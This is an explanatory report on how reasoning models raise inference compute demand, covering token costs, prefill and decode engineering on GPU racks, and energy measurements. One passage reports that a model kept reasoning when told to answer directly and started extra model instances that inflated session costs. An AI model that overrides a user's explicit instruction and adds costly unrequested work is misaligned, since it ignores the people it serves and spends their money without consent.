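# Inference Compute Demand from Reasoning Models and Forecasts of Available Compute

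## What inference compute is and why reasoning models use more of it

Inference compute is the computation a trained AI model uses when it runs, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training compute is the computation used to create the model. For years, developers improved language models mainly by increasing training compute. Since late 2024, they have also improved them by having the model write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, which uses extra computation every time someone runs the model. This extra computation affects what AI services cost and how many chips the world needs.

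### One question answered twice

Language models read and write text as tokens, pieces somewhat shorter on average than an English word. A model writes its answer one token after another, and every token takes another pass through the model, so the computation in an answer grows roughly with its length. (The exact cost also depends on how the model reads its input in parallel, called prefill, and writes its output step by step, called decode, and on the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that it rereads for each new one.)

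Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to replace an old fridge with one that uses less electricity. If the model answers directly, it might write about 300 tokens, giving a rule of thumb about old fridges and some advice on reading the energy label. If it reasons first, it writes a chain of thought, which is the intermediate working that comes before the final reply. It might estimate how much electricity each fridge uses in a year, multiply by the price of electricity, compare the saving with the purchase price, find a mix-up between monthly and yearly figures, and redo that part. The final reply is about as long as the direct answer and may be better.

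If a model writes a 3,000-token chain of thought before a 300-token reply, it generates 3,300 tokens, eleven times as many as the reply alone. An answer on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, uses the same numbers to explain that the customer pays for all 3,300. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a list price of $50 per million output tokens for the company's flagship model of September 2026. At that price, the reply alone would cost 1.5 cents, and the reply with its reasoning would cost 16.5 cents. The 1.5-cent figure is only for comparison, because GPT-6 Astra has no setting for a direct answer.

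The ratio of eleven is an illustration, and real ratios vary widely. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The same 300-token reply could therefore require about 300 hidden tokens or about 30,000. Customers cannot read OpenAI's reasoning tokens through its programming interface, but they pay for them at the output rate. If a request reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, customers can be charged without receiving an answer.

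A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at solving problems.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

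The common unit for the computing power of whole fleets of chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia data-centre processor. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The cumulative world total was above 15 million H100e at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

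H100e measures only arithmetic capacity, but memory and the links between chips also limit a running model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to an Epoch AI index that includes these other limits, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100e may therefore understate how fast the supply of usable inference is growing.

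### From o1 to reasoning by default

Before reasoning models, the standard way to improve a language model was to scale up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. According to the paper, reports from leading laboratories by the end of that period suggested that models substantially larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains in practical use, possibly because high-quality training text was running short.

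OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more time spent reasoning on each question. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. The gap reflects both o1's extra training and its longer answers, so it does not measure the effect of either alone. Human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some natural-language tasks, so the improvement was not general.

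With reasoning models, buyers who wanted better answers no longer had to wait for a developer to train a bigger model. They could pay for a longer chain of thought from an existing one. Longer reasoning can therefore substitute for some training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models with about 10^24 FLOP of training needed 1.6 million inference tokens to reach a score that models with ten times the training reached with 111,300, a factor of about 14. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, so the estimate is rough even on its own figures. Scores also levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given inference budget.

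During 2025, reasoning moved from specialist products into default ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August 2025, replaced GPT-4o and several separate reasoning models as the default in ChatGPT. According to 9to5Mac, it automatically routed each request either to a quick answer or to deeper reasoning. Programmers who build on these models were instead given settings to control the amount of reasoning. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* says that a Claude model at the "low" setting skips reasoning for simple tasks, while at "max" it always reasons, with no constraint on depth. Together AI, a company that hosts models for others, sorts its reasoning models by how much control the customer has: some always reason, some let the customer turn reasoning off, and some let the customer set the level of effort.

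By November 2026, several flagship models no longer let programmers turn reasoning off. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an error if a programmer tries to disable it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests for no reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the lower-tier models GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as still able to answer without reasoning.

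OpenAI and Anthropic both describe models that adjust their reasoning to the task, so not every answer grows longer. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra beat earlier models on several evaluations while writing substantially fewer tokens. But customers have lost some control over how much a model reasons. In Anthropic's testing, Claude Fable 5.2 set to medium effort or above still reasoned when the prompt asked it to answer directly. The extra inference can also go beyond one long chain of thought. On coding work at high settings, the same model sometimes started other model instances to review its work, and these can make up a large part of a session's cost.

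### Inference inside training

Developers also run models on a large scale while still training them, as in reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer and has it write many attempts, each with its own chain of thought. Software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make successful lines of reasoning more likely. The cycle then repeats. The model writes these attempts the same way it answers customers, token by token on the same sort of chip, so longer chains of thought require more compute in both cases.

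Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training. He gives only thin, second-hand evidence of how much inference happens during training. xAI reportedly used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, but the reinforcement learning total includes updating the model's parameters as well as generating trial answers. Reports also suggest that OpenAI ran o1 many times to produce training data for its successor, o3.

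The game of Go provides a better-documented case. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paired a neural network, which suggested promising moves, with a search procedure that ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. The search made it a far stronger player than the network alone but required far more computation. DeepMind had this slow version play 25,000 games against itself, trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the system reached an Elo rating (the standard scale of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network still rated 3,055. The inference used during training had therefore produced a network that played at professional level on its own, but the remaining 2,100 points or so still required a search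 at every move.

It is less certain whether developers can do the same with language models. In October 2025, Ord thought it plausible but noted that no laboratory had yet visibly succeeded. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the preconditions have since been met, because falling inference costs have made it cheap to produce good chains of thought for later training, but he concedes that he cannot tell from his data whether anyone has succeeded.

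Trial answers count as training compute for accounting purposes because they go into creating a model, but technically, generating them is inference. Developers also use finished models in their own research to run experiments and write code, which is neither training nor serving (running models for customers). To interpret a claim that inference takes half of a company's compute, readers need to know which of these activities it includes.

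### Costs shared and costs repeated

A developer pays for training once, and every later use of the model shares the bill. Inference costs recur with each use. If training costs T, the model gives N answers over its lifetime, and each answer costs c to produce, then the average cost of an answer is

T/N + c.

Producing more answers lowers the training cost per answer but not the cost of producing each one. In a hypothetical case, training costs $500 million, the model gives 100 billion answers, and a direct answer costs one cent to produce. Training adds half a cent per answer, so the average cost is 1.5 cents. Doubling the number of answers cuts the training share to a quarter of a cent and the average to 1.25 cents. If every answer instead includes the chain of thought from the fridge example, which makes it eleven times as expensive to produce, the average is 11.5 cents for 100 billion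 answers and 11.25 cents for 200 billion.

That is why Ord expects heavy inference to change a business that used to resemble software, with a large upfront cost and cheap copies. Heavy inference also limits how widely a developer can deploy a new model. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer that uses 100 times as much inference per task can run only one hundredth as many tasks at once. Someone who steals a model's parameters, or downloads published ones, avoids the cost of training but still has to pay c.

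An advantage of inference compute is that users can direct it to the tasks that need it. They can put a thousand times more computation into a hard mathematics problem than into a simple request, whereas a larger pre-trained model needs more computation for every request. The division between training and inference is a little blurred, however, because training choices help to set c. Developers can use extra training compute to train a smaller model on more text than the standard scaling rules recommend, so that each token takes less computation at inference. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size has been falling by about 42% a year relative to what those rules would suggest. Longer chains of thought increase the computation per answer while lower computation per token reduces it, so neither trend alone determines the total.

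### What remains to be measured

The factor of eleven above counts only tokens, so it assumes that every token requires the same hardware resources, which is only approximately true.

The answer affects what different users can run. A company with a large budget, a hobbyist with one graphics card and a criminal with a stolen model all face the cost of c, but they need very different numbers of answers. Ord points out that someone who wants high performance on only a few dangerous tasks may find a high cost per task acceptable.

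In mid-2026, Epoch AI's researchers found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Engineering calculations, controlled tests and price records help estimate how much compute and money longer reasoning takes and how much it improves a model's answers. Usage and company records, forecasting models and estimates of misuse help estimate how much inference people will want, how much the chips can supply, and who will be able to run it.

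## Engineering calculations of what a longer chain of thought costs

Engineers can use the dimensions of a model and the speed and memory of the chips to calculate how many operations a response takes, how much data the chips must move, and how long each stage lasts. They then don't have to assume that every token costs the same. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, did this for several well-known models on Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) did it for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on newer chips. Kimi K2.6 is a good worked example because its dimensions are public.

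### Reading the question, then writing the answer

During prefill, the model computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each input token, and the chips store them in the KV cache. During decode, every output token adds keys and values to the cache, and the model reads the whole cache to produce the next token.

Each parameter that the model uses for a token contributes one multiplication and one addition. In both stages, therefore,

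FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + attention FLOP.

The calculation counts only active parameters because Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it consists of parallel sub-networks called experts. According to Nvidia, each token passes through only 8 of the 384 experts, so about 32 billion of the model's one trillion parameters are active for each token. That comes to about 64 billion FLOP per token before counting attention.

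Attention is the step in which a token consults the cache, so its cost rises with the amount of text already there:

attention FLOP per token = 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers.

Context length is the number of tokens in the cache. Heads and layers are repeated components of the model, and Kimi K2.6 has 64 heads in each of 61 layers. The cache itself occupies

KV cache bytes = numbers stored per token in each layer × layers × bytes per number × tokens.

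Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 MB to store the keys and values for 8,000 tokens, or 35 KB per token, at one byte per number. This is low because the model uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses them. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) gives 328 KB per token for a 70-billion-parameter model without that compression, at two bytes per number. At that rate, 8,000 tokens would take about 2.6 GB.

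To get from operations and bytes to time, Epoch AI takes whichever of two durations is longer:

stage time = max(FLOP ÷ FLOP/s, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chips can move data between memory and their arithmetic units. Taking the longer duration is reasonable because the chips can load the next layer's parameters while they calculate with the current layer's.

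Epoch AI bases its calculations on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack has a peak speed of 7.2×10^17 FLOP/s at 4-bit precision and a memory bandwidth of 576 TB per second. Prefilling an 8,000-token input takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user. Loading the 500 GB of parameters takes 0.9 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, and writing the cache adds almost no time. Prefill for a hundred users therefore takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of data movement. The chips use each parameter for thousands of tokens every time they load it, so arithmetic speed determines how long prefill takes.

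Decode, by contrast, is limited by memory bandwidth. Each pass through the model produces only one token per user, but the rack must load the parameters again and read every user's cache. Writing 1,000 tokens for each user after an 8,000-token input takes 868 milliseconds to load parameters, plus half a millisecond per user to read caches. The arithmetic takes about 0.3 milliseconds per user. For a hundred users, data movement takes 918 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 30, so most of the arithmetic capacity is idle.

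Arif and colleagues measured the same pattern on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Prefill used 20% to 30% of the available memory bandwidth, depending on the model. Decode used about 85% with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 65% with one of 405 billion. Reasoning requests have short questions and long outputs, and on these the server spent more than 99% of its time in decode. (Two of the four researchers work for Micron, which sells memory chips, but the result is what the formulas predict.)

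### One model, two answer lengths

If Kimi K2.6 answers a 200-token question directly in 300 tokens, it processes 500 tokens, which takes about 3.2×10^13 FLOP, excluding attention. If it writes an 8,000-token chain of thought first, the output grows to 8,300 tokens, the total to 8,500, and the computation to about 5.4×10^14 FLOP. The output is 28 times as long, and the computation is 17 times as large.

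Suppose the person attaches a report, so that the input is 8,000 tokens long. The direct answer then takes about 5.3×10^14 FLOP and the reasoned one about 1.04×10^15. The output is again 28 times as long, but the FLOP only roughly double, because the model has to process the report in both cases. The number of parameters cancels out of both ratios, so they would be the same for a model of any size if attention were negligible.

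For Kimi K2.6, the arithmetic for attention is not negligible at these lengths. Compressing the cache saves memory but adds arithmetic, and Epoch AI estimates that it increases attention FLOP during decode roughly fourfold. By its formula, generating a token with 8,000 tokens already in the cache takes about 64 billion FLOP for attention, as much as for all the active parameters. Including attention raises the ratio for the short question from 17 to about 25, and the ratio for the report from 2 to about 3. Erdil finds that attention arithmetic often becomes the limit for models with this kind of cache at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

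The chain of thought also takes up memory. Its 8,000 tokens add about 280 MB to the cache, which is tiny next to the rack's 13.4 TB. But a thousand such requests at once add 280 GB, and each request holds its memory until it finishes. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) notes that language models differ from many other online services because a request's memory use keeps growing while it is processed.

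### Many users on one rack

Companies that serve models process many users' requests together in a batch, so the chips load the parameters only once per decode step for the whole batch. On Epoch AI's rack, each step loads 500 GB of parameters, which works out to 500 GB per token with one user and 1 GB per token with 500 users.

Batching does not reduce the cache reads needed per request, because each cache belongs to a single request. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, estimate that with large batches and a context of one million tokens, reading caches accounts for more than 94% of a decode step in current models that attend to the full context. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that memory bandwidth limits attention during decode at any batch size.

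The table applies Epoch AI's formulas to the direct and the reasoned answer, assuming a batch of 500 similar users, peak chip speeds, and prefill and decode that run one after the other. Each entry is the reasoned answer's figure divided by the direct answer's.

| Measure | 200-token input | 8,000-token input |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 28 | 28 |
| FLOP, without attention | 17 | 2 |
| FLOP, with attention | 25 | 3 |
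| Time on the rack | 30 | 13 |
| Cache memory × time held | 340 | 41 |

Resource use therefore does not rise in proportion to the token count. With the report attached, FLOP badly understate the increase in rack time, because the added tokens all fall in decode, where each operation takes far more rack time than in prefill. With the short question, rack time rises slightly more than the token count, because later tokens have a longer cache to read. The last row matters when memory is the scarce resource. Its values are large because it multiplies the size of the cache by the time the cache stays in memory, and both increase.

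Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, calculate how inference compute grows with the length of a chain of thought. Each new token requires reading the cache for all the earlier ones, so total cache reading grows with the square of the output length, and doubling a long chain of thought roughly quadruples the reading. They estimate that beyond about 4,000 generated tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the arithmetic on parameters.

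That range is much higher than anything in the Kimi K2.6 example, for two reasons. Sadhukhan and colleagues mostly studied Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which have large caches for their size. The smallest needs a 3.5 GB cache for 32,000 tokens, while the model itself takes up only 1.2 GB. They also convert memory traffic into an equivalent number of FLOP, which gives cache reading a large weight. They conclude that a small model with a very long chain of thought is less efficient than FLOP counts alone imply. Among the Qwen3 models, they found it better to increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before lengthening the reasoning.

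### How large a batch can get

A larger batch spreads the cost of loading parameters over more users, but only up to a point. For short contexts on a single chip, Erdil gives the best batch size as

bytes per parameter × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth).

For an H100 running a model at 16-bit precision, this comes to about 300 requests. With fewer, the chip sits idle for part of the time while it reads from memory, and adding more delays everyone's tokens without lowering the cost per token.

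Reasoning models may run out of memory before they reach the ideal batch size. Arif and colleagues sent 10,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on one H200 and varied how many it could process at once. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 shortened the wait for the first token but increased the average time per output token from 0.08 to 0.48 seconds. The caches had filled the memory, so the serving software had to pause requests in progress, drop their caches, and often recompute them later. Requests finished soonest with a limit of about 2,000.

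Adding chips does not automatically solve this. A batch of 2,000 requests took 857 seconds when each of eight chips held its own copy of a 32-billion-parameter model. The same batch took 484 seconds when each pair of chips shared a copy, which left more room for caches.

*Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size. The ordinary models typically used under 3% of the cache space, while the reasoning models' use varied between 3% and 70% in extreme cases. Hard problems also kept running long after easy ones had finished, which left much of the hardware idle. Some of that idleness arose because the researchers sent new requests only after a whole batch had finished, whereas a busy service can fill the gaps with other customers' requests.

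When memory is sufficient, long reasoning need not slow other users much. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes a test of an 8-billion-parameter model handling 56 simultaneous requests on a single Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. When the researchers switched 42 of the background requests from fast answers to reasoning, the six fast-answer requests they were timing slowed by only 0.15 seconds on average. Those six may have finished before the background caches grew long. The test covers one small model on one card, but it suggests that how much reasoning slows other users depends on how close the system is to its memory limit.

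### Chunked prefill and speculative decoding

Since prefill leaves memory bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic idle, a provider can gain by running them together. In chunked prefill, the serving software cuts new users' inputs into pieces and processes them alongside the decode steps of users whose answers are under way. If the overlap is perfect, a batch takes as long as the total arithmetic or the total data movement, whichever is greater. For requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI gets

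time per batch ≈ max(1.5 × users, 869 + 0.5 × users) milliseconds.

The two terms are equal at about 869 users. Adding users raises the rack's total output up to that number, after which total output stays flat and each user waits longer. The crossover is approximate, partly because the article gives decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in this formula. Using 0.3 would move the crossover to about 1,090 users.

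Chunked prefill helps direct answers more than reasoned ones. In the example with the attached report, perfect overlap of prefill and decode would cut the direct answer's time on the rack by about a third, because its short decode fits within the time needed for prefill. The reasoned answer would save only about 5%, so the ratio of its rack time to the direct answer's would rise from 13 to about 19. This assumes that all users send the same kind of request. On a mixed service, arithmetic capacity left idle during one customer's long chain of thought can be used to process another customer's documents.

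Speculative decoding speeds up decode by having a small, fast draft model propose the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. In the version Erdil describes, the main model accepts or rejects each proposed token based on the probabilities both models assigned to it. At the first rejection, it replaces that token with its own choice and discards the rest of the draft. This rule ensures that the final text has exactly the same probability distribution as if the main model had written it alone.

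The saving depends on how often the main model accepts. If it accepts each token with probability a and the draft model proposes k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^k) / (1 − a).

Erdil found acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for Llama models in speculative decoding. With an 80% rate and four proposed tokens, each pass yields about three tokens, so the main model loads its parameters and reads the cache about a third as often. He estimates that the technique can double the speed of a large model at the same cost per token. Epoch AI assumes a gain of three times in decode but 1.6 to 2 times overall, because prefill gets no faster. A service that mostly writes long chains of thought should come closer to the threefold gain, as long as memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

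Even so, extra chips can speed up a single chain of thought only up to a point. At 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI considers acceptable, 8,300 tokens take about four minutes. Splitting the model across more chips makes it faster at first, but the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the resulting delays grow with the number of chips. Erdil calculates a maximum of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3, another mixture-of-experts model, on 14 H100s with speculative decoding. At that speed, the same response would still take 39 seconds, and the chips could serve only one user at a time.

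### Checking the calculation against benchmark runs

All the figures so far assume that chips reach their advertised speeds. To correct for this, Epoch AI adjusted three numbers in its model to fit speeds measured in 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share Kimi K2.6's architecture. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of serving experiments by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

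Epoch AI's 30% is low compared with the 75% of peak bandwidth that Erdil assumes chips sustain and the 65% to 85% that Arif and colleagues measured in decode. But Epoch AI does not model traffic between chips separately, so its figure includes time lost to that traffic and is not quite comparable with the other two.

With these corrections, the estimate for one GB200 rack is about 400,000 output tokens per second for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Without them, it was 610,000 or 640,000 (the article gives both). Across the benchmark runs, the uncorrected calculation overestimated throughput by a factor of five on average. It was more accurate on high-throughput runs, which resemble a fully loaded rack. The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the largest Kimi runs in the collection were much smaller than a full rack.

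Longer contexts sharply reduce throughput. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for all GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, raising the input from 8,000 tokens to 25,000 and 128,000 while keeping the output at 1,000. Output per second fell by 70% with 25,000 input tokens and by about 97% with 128,000. If a single rack's output fell in the same proportions, it would drop from 400,000 tokens per second to about 120,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit also falls, from 869 users to 130 at 25,000 tokens.

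These drops probably overstate the effect of a long chain of thought. In the 128,000-token case, the rack prefills 128 tokens for every token it generates. A model that fills its context with its own reasoning does almost no prefill, and its cache is much smaller than its final size for most of the response.

Erdil uses Mistral Large 2, which caches 360 KB per token, to isolate the cost of reading the cache. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips must read 36 GB of cache for every token they generate. Once a batch has more than seven users, the chips read more data from the cache than from the model's 244 GB of parameters. At $2 per hour for an H100, cache reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 caches only about 60 KB per token, and Erdil expects it to be around six times cheaper at that context length when speed is not a priority.

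### Missing inputs

For closed models, outsiders do not know the inputs to the formulas. Epoch AI can only guess at the size of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model of April 2026, from its price. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. If OpenAI keeps half of what it charges and Moonshot AI sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost, GPT-5.5 must be significantly larger. But the profit margins are also guesses, and outsiders cannot infer the size of a model's cache from its price.

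Epoch AI's calculation also treats each request as a single exchange. In a long conversation or a coding session, the model receives the same earlier text at every turn. Providers can keep the cache from the previous turn and skip most of the prefill, a technique called prefix caching. *Tutti* (2026) puts the saving at up to about 90% of the cost per token. Caching reduces the compute needed for both kinds of answer, but by a larger proportion for direct answers. If the 8,000-token report is already in the cache, the model processes only 300 new tokens for a direct answer and 8,300 for a reasoned one, and the FLOP ratio excluding attention rises from 2 back to 28.

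New designs could change the formulas. Ho and colleagues prompted models to indicate, as they generated a response, which part of a long document was needed, so that the chips could skip the rest of the cache. This cut the number of cached tokens read per response by 46% for one model and 20% for another, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points respectively. The researchers had to switch off the models' built-in thinking mode because the models did not follow the instructions in that mode, so it is uncertain how much the method would save on a long chain of thought.

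The hardest input to find is how many users each rack serves at once in daily use. Benchmark testers choose the load, whereas a live service has quiet hours and sudden peaks. With 50 users on the rack instead of 500, each user's share of parameter loading rises from 1 GB to 10 GB per token. In the example with the report, the chips would then move about seven times as much data per chain-of-thought token for the same model, question and answer.

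## Controlled tests of reasoning length and of what extra inference buys

The calculations above assumed an 8,000-token chain of thought. Researchers can measure how many tokens or how much energy each answer actually takes by giving the same questions to several models, or to one model with reasoning switched on and off. They can also raise a model's token limit step by step and count how many more problems it solves. Because researchers control the questions, settings and limit, they can isolate the effect of longer reasoning much better than they could from sales or usage figures. But these tests don't measure how often customers ask for long reasoning.

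### Token counts on the same questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs every model through the same set of tests, which consisted of seven evaluations in 2025. AI Engineer (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, wrote 7 million tokens over the whole set, while OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 72 million at its high reasoning setting and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 130 million. The two reasoning models wrote about 10 and 19 times as much as GPT-4.1. They also scored higher, but they differ from GPT-4.1 in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

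Reasoning models also differ a great deal from one another. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared open-weight and closed models in 2025 on 19 questions: five trivial knowledge questions (such as the capital of Australia), six competition mathematics problems, and eight logic puzzles, most of them variants of two famous ones. Because closed models usually hide their chain of thought, the researchers counted billed tokens.

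Open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The gap was widest on the trivial questions, where most open-weight models used about four times as many tokens as the closed models that used the fewest. The Magistral models, from the French company Mistral, used up to ten times as many on those questions, but only about three times as many on mathematics. A question with a one-word answer took hundreds of tokens on average across all the models.

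Published chains of thought show that some tokens go to checking answers and to tangents. When asked which continent Brazil is on, DeepSeek-R1 produced the answer, a check of it, speculation about whether the user was doing a school assignment, and a possible remark about the southern hemisphere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b restated the question and answered it. On a problem about apple trees, both models reached the right answer, but DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. Both models are open-weight, so the gap probably comes from how developers train their models rather than from publishing the weights.

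When Nous Research changed the numbers in a mathematics problem, the models used almost the same number of tokens as before. They used many more when it altered a logic puzzle so that the well-known answer no longer applied, and they reasoned longest on a puzzle with no solution. The set of questions is too small to give precise ratios, and the researchers left out harder problems that would have taken some models past 30,000 tokens.

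*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that now includes models from 2026. It compares 37 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science. GPT-5.4 at medium effort answered 82.0% correctly with an average of 3,177 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting answered 82.5% correctly with 83,585 tokens, about 26 times as many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still cost less, at $4.70 for the full run compared with $9.50, because its price per token is much lower. The researchers chose questions on which models' token counts varied most, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

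Larger models sometimes use fewer tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the 9-billion-parameter model generated 4.4 times as many tokens on average as the 397-billion-parameter model and was less accurate (21.5% versus 67.5%). The smaller model costs less per token, but its longer outputs offset part of that saving.

Answers are getting longer over time for some models and shorter for others. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that models' responses to benchmark questions were growing longer, and Du and colleagues cite its estimate that reasoning models' outputs grew about fivefold a year. But Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481 tokens on OckBench, compared with 28,582 for Claude Opus 4.6, and its accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points lower. Nous Research had already found that developers of closed models were shortening outputs from one version to the next, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models produced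 longer outputs than their predecessors. Developers can evidently reverse the trend, so the fivefold rate is a poor basis for a long extrapolation.

### Energy with reasoning on and off

Energy measurements capture some of what token counts miss, including the cost of reading a growing cache. The best-known figure comes from the AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce. As Fortune (2025) reported, models that reasoned used 30 times as much energy on average to answer 1,000 written prompts as models that could not reason or had the feature switched off. AllMind's *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* adds that the project tested 40 open models on identical hardware. (Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) gives an average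 of 100 times, which conflicts with both of these reports.)

Some models far exceeded that average. AllMind lists a DeepSeek-R1 model that used 50 watt-hours for the 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 with it on, a factor of about 150. Microsoft's Phi 4 went from 18 watt-hours to 9,462, a factor of more than 500.

In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) found a much smaller difference. They tested 86 open-weight models on hardware ranging from a consumer graphics card to a server with eight H100s, using seven benchmarks covering instruction following, knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. In the 44 cases where they could run the same model on the same hardware with reasoning off and on, turning it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average.

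The same measurements confirm that tokens are an imperfect guide to energy. When Yang and Armour compared pairs of models, the model that wrote more tokens used less energy in 18% to 24% of cases. Two models from Google's Gemma family wrote almost equally long answers without reasoning, yet one used 23 times as much energy as the other. Tokens late in a long output took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as early ones. That fits the engineering calculations, in which long caches add memory traffic and reduce the number of requests a chip can handle at once. These figures cover only the graphics processors, not cooling or other overheads.

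*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with one model and two sets of mathematics problems. With reasoning on, the model wrote 21% more tokens on MATH-500, the easier set, and 75% more on AIME. Energy per token changed by less than 0.4%, so energy per problem rose about as much as the token count.

Tests of small models on modest hardware gave higher multipliers. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) compared reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary models on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the reasoning models were over 7% more accurate and used at least 20 times as much energy per question. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) found that a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, which reasons by default, used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models.

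### Why the multipliers differ so much

| Source | Comparison | Measure | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | One model, reasoning off and on, MATH-500 | Energy per problem | 1.2 |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | The same model on AIME | Energy per problem | 1.8 |
| Yang and Armour | 44 pairs, same model off and on, seven benchmarks | GPU energy | 3.7 on average |
| *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* | One small reasoning model and similar models | GPU energy per prompt | About 10 |
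| AI Engineer | Two reasoning models and GPT-4.1, seven evaluations | Output tokens | 10 and 19 |
| *EdgeReasoning* | Small reasoning models and small ordinary ones | Energy per question | At least 20 |
| Fortune | AI Energy Score, 1,000 prompts | Energy | 30 on average |

Much of the spread comes from how long the answer is without reasoning. On AIME, the model in *Where Does the Energy Go?* wrote 5,991 tokens per problem with reasoning switched off, presumably because it put its working into the visible answer. Switching reasoning on added about 4,500 tokens, which multiplied the total by 1.8. The same 4,500 tokens would multiply a 300-token answer by 16 and a 10-token answer by about 450. Factors in the hundreds, like Phi 4's, are therefore plausible when direct answers are very short, and a few such models can raise the mean considerably.

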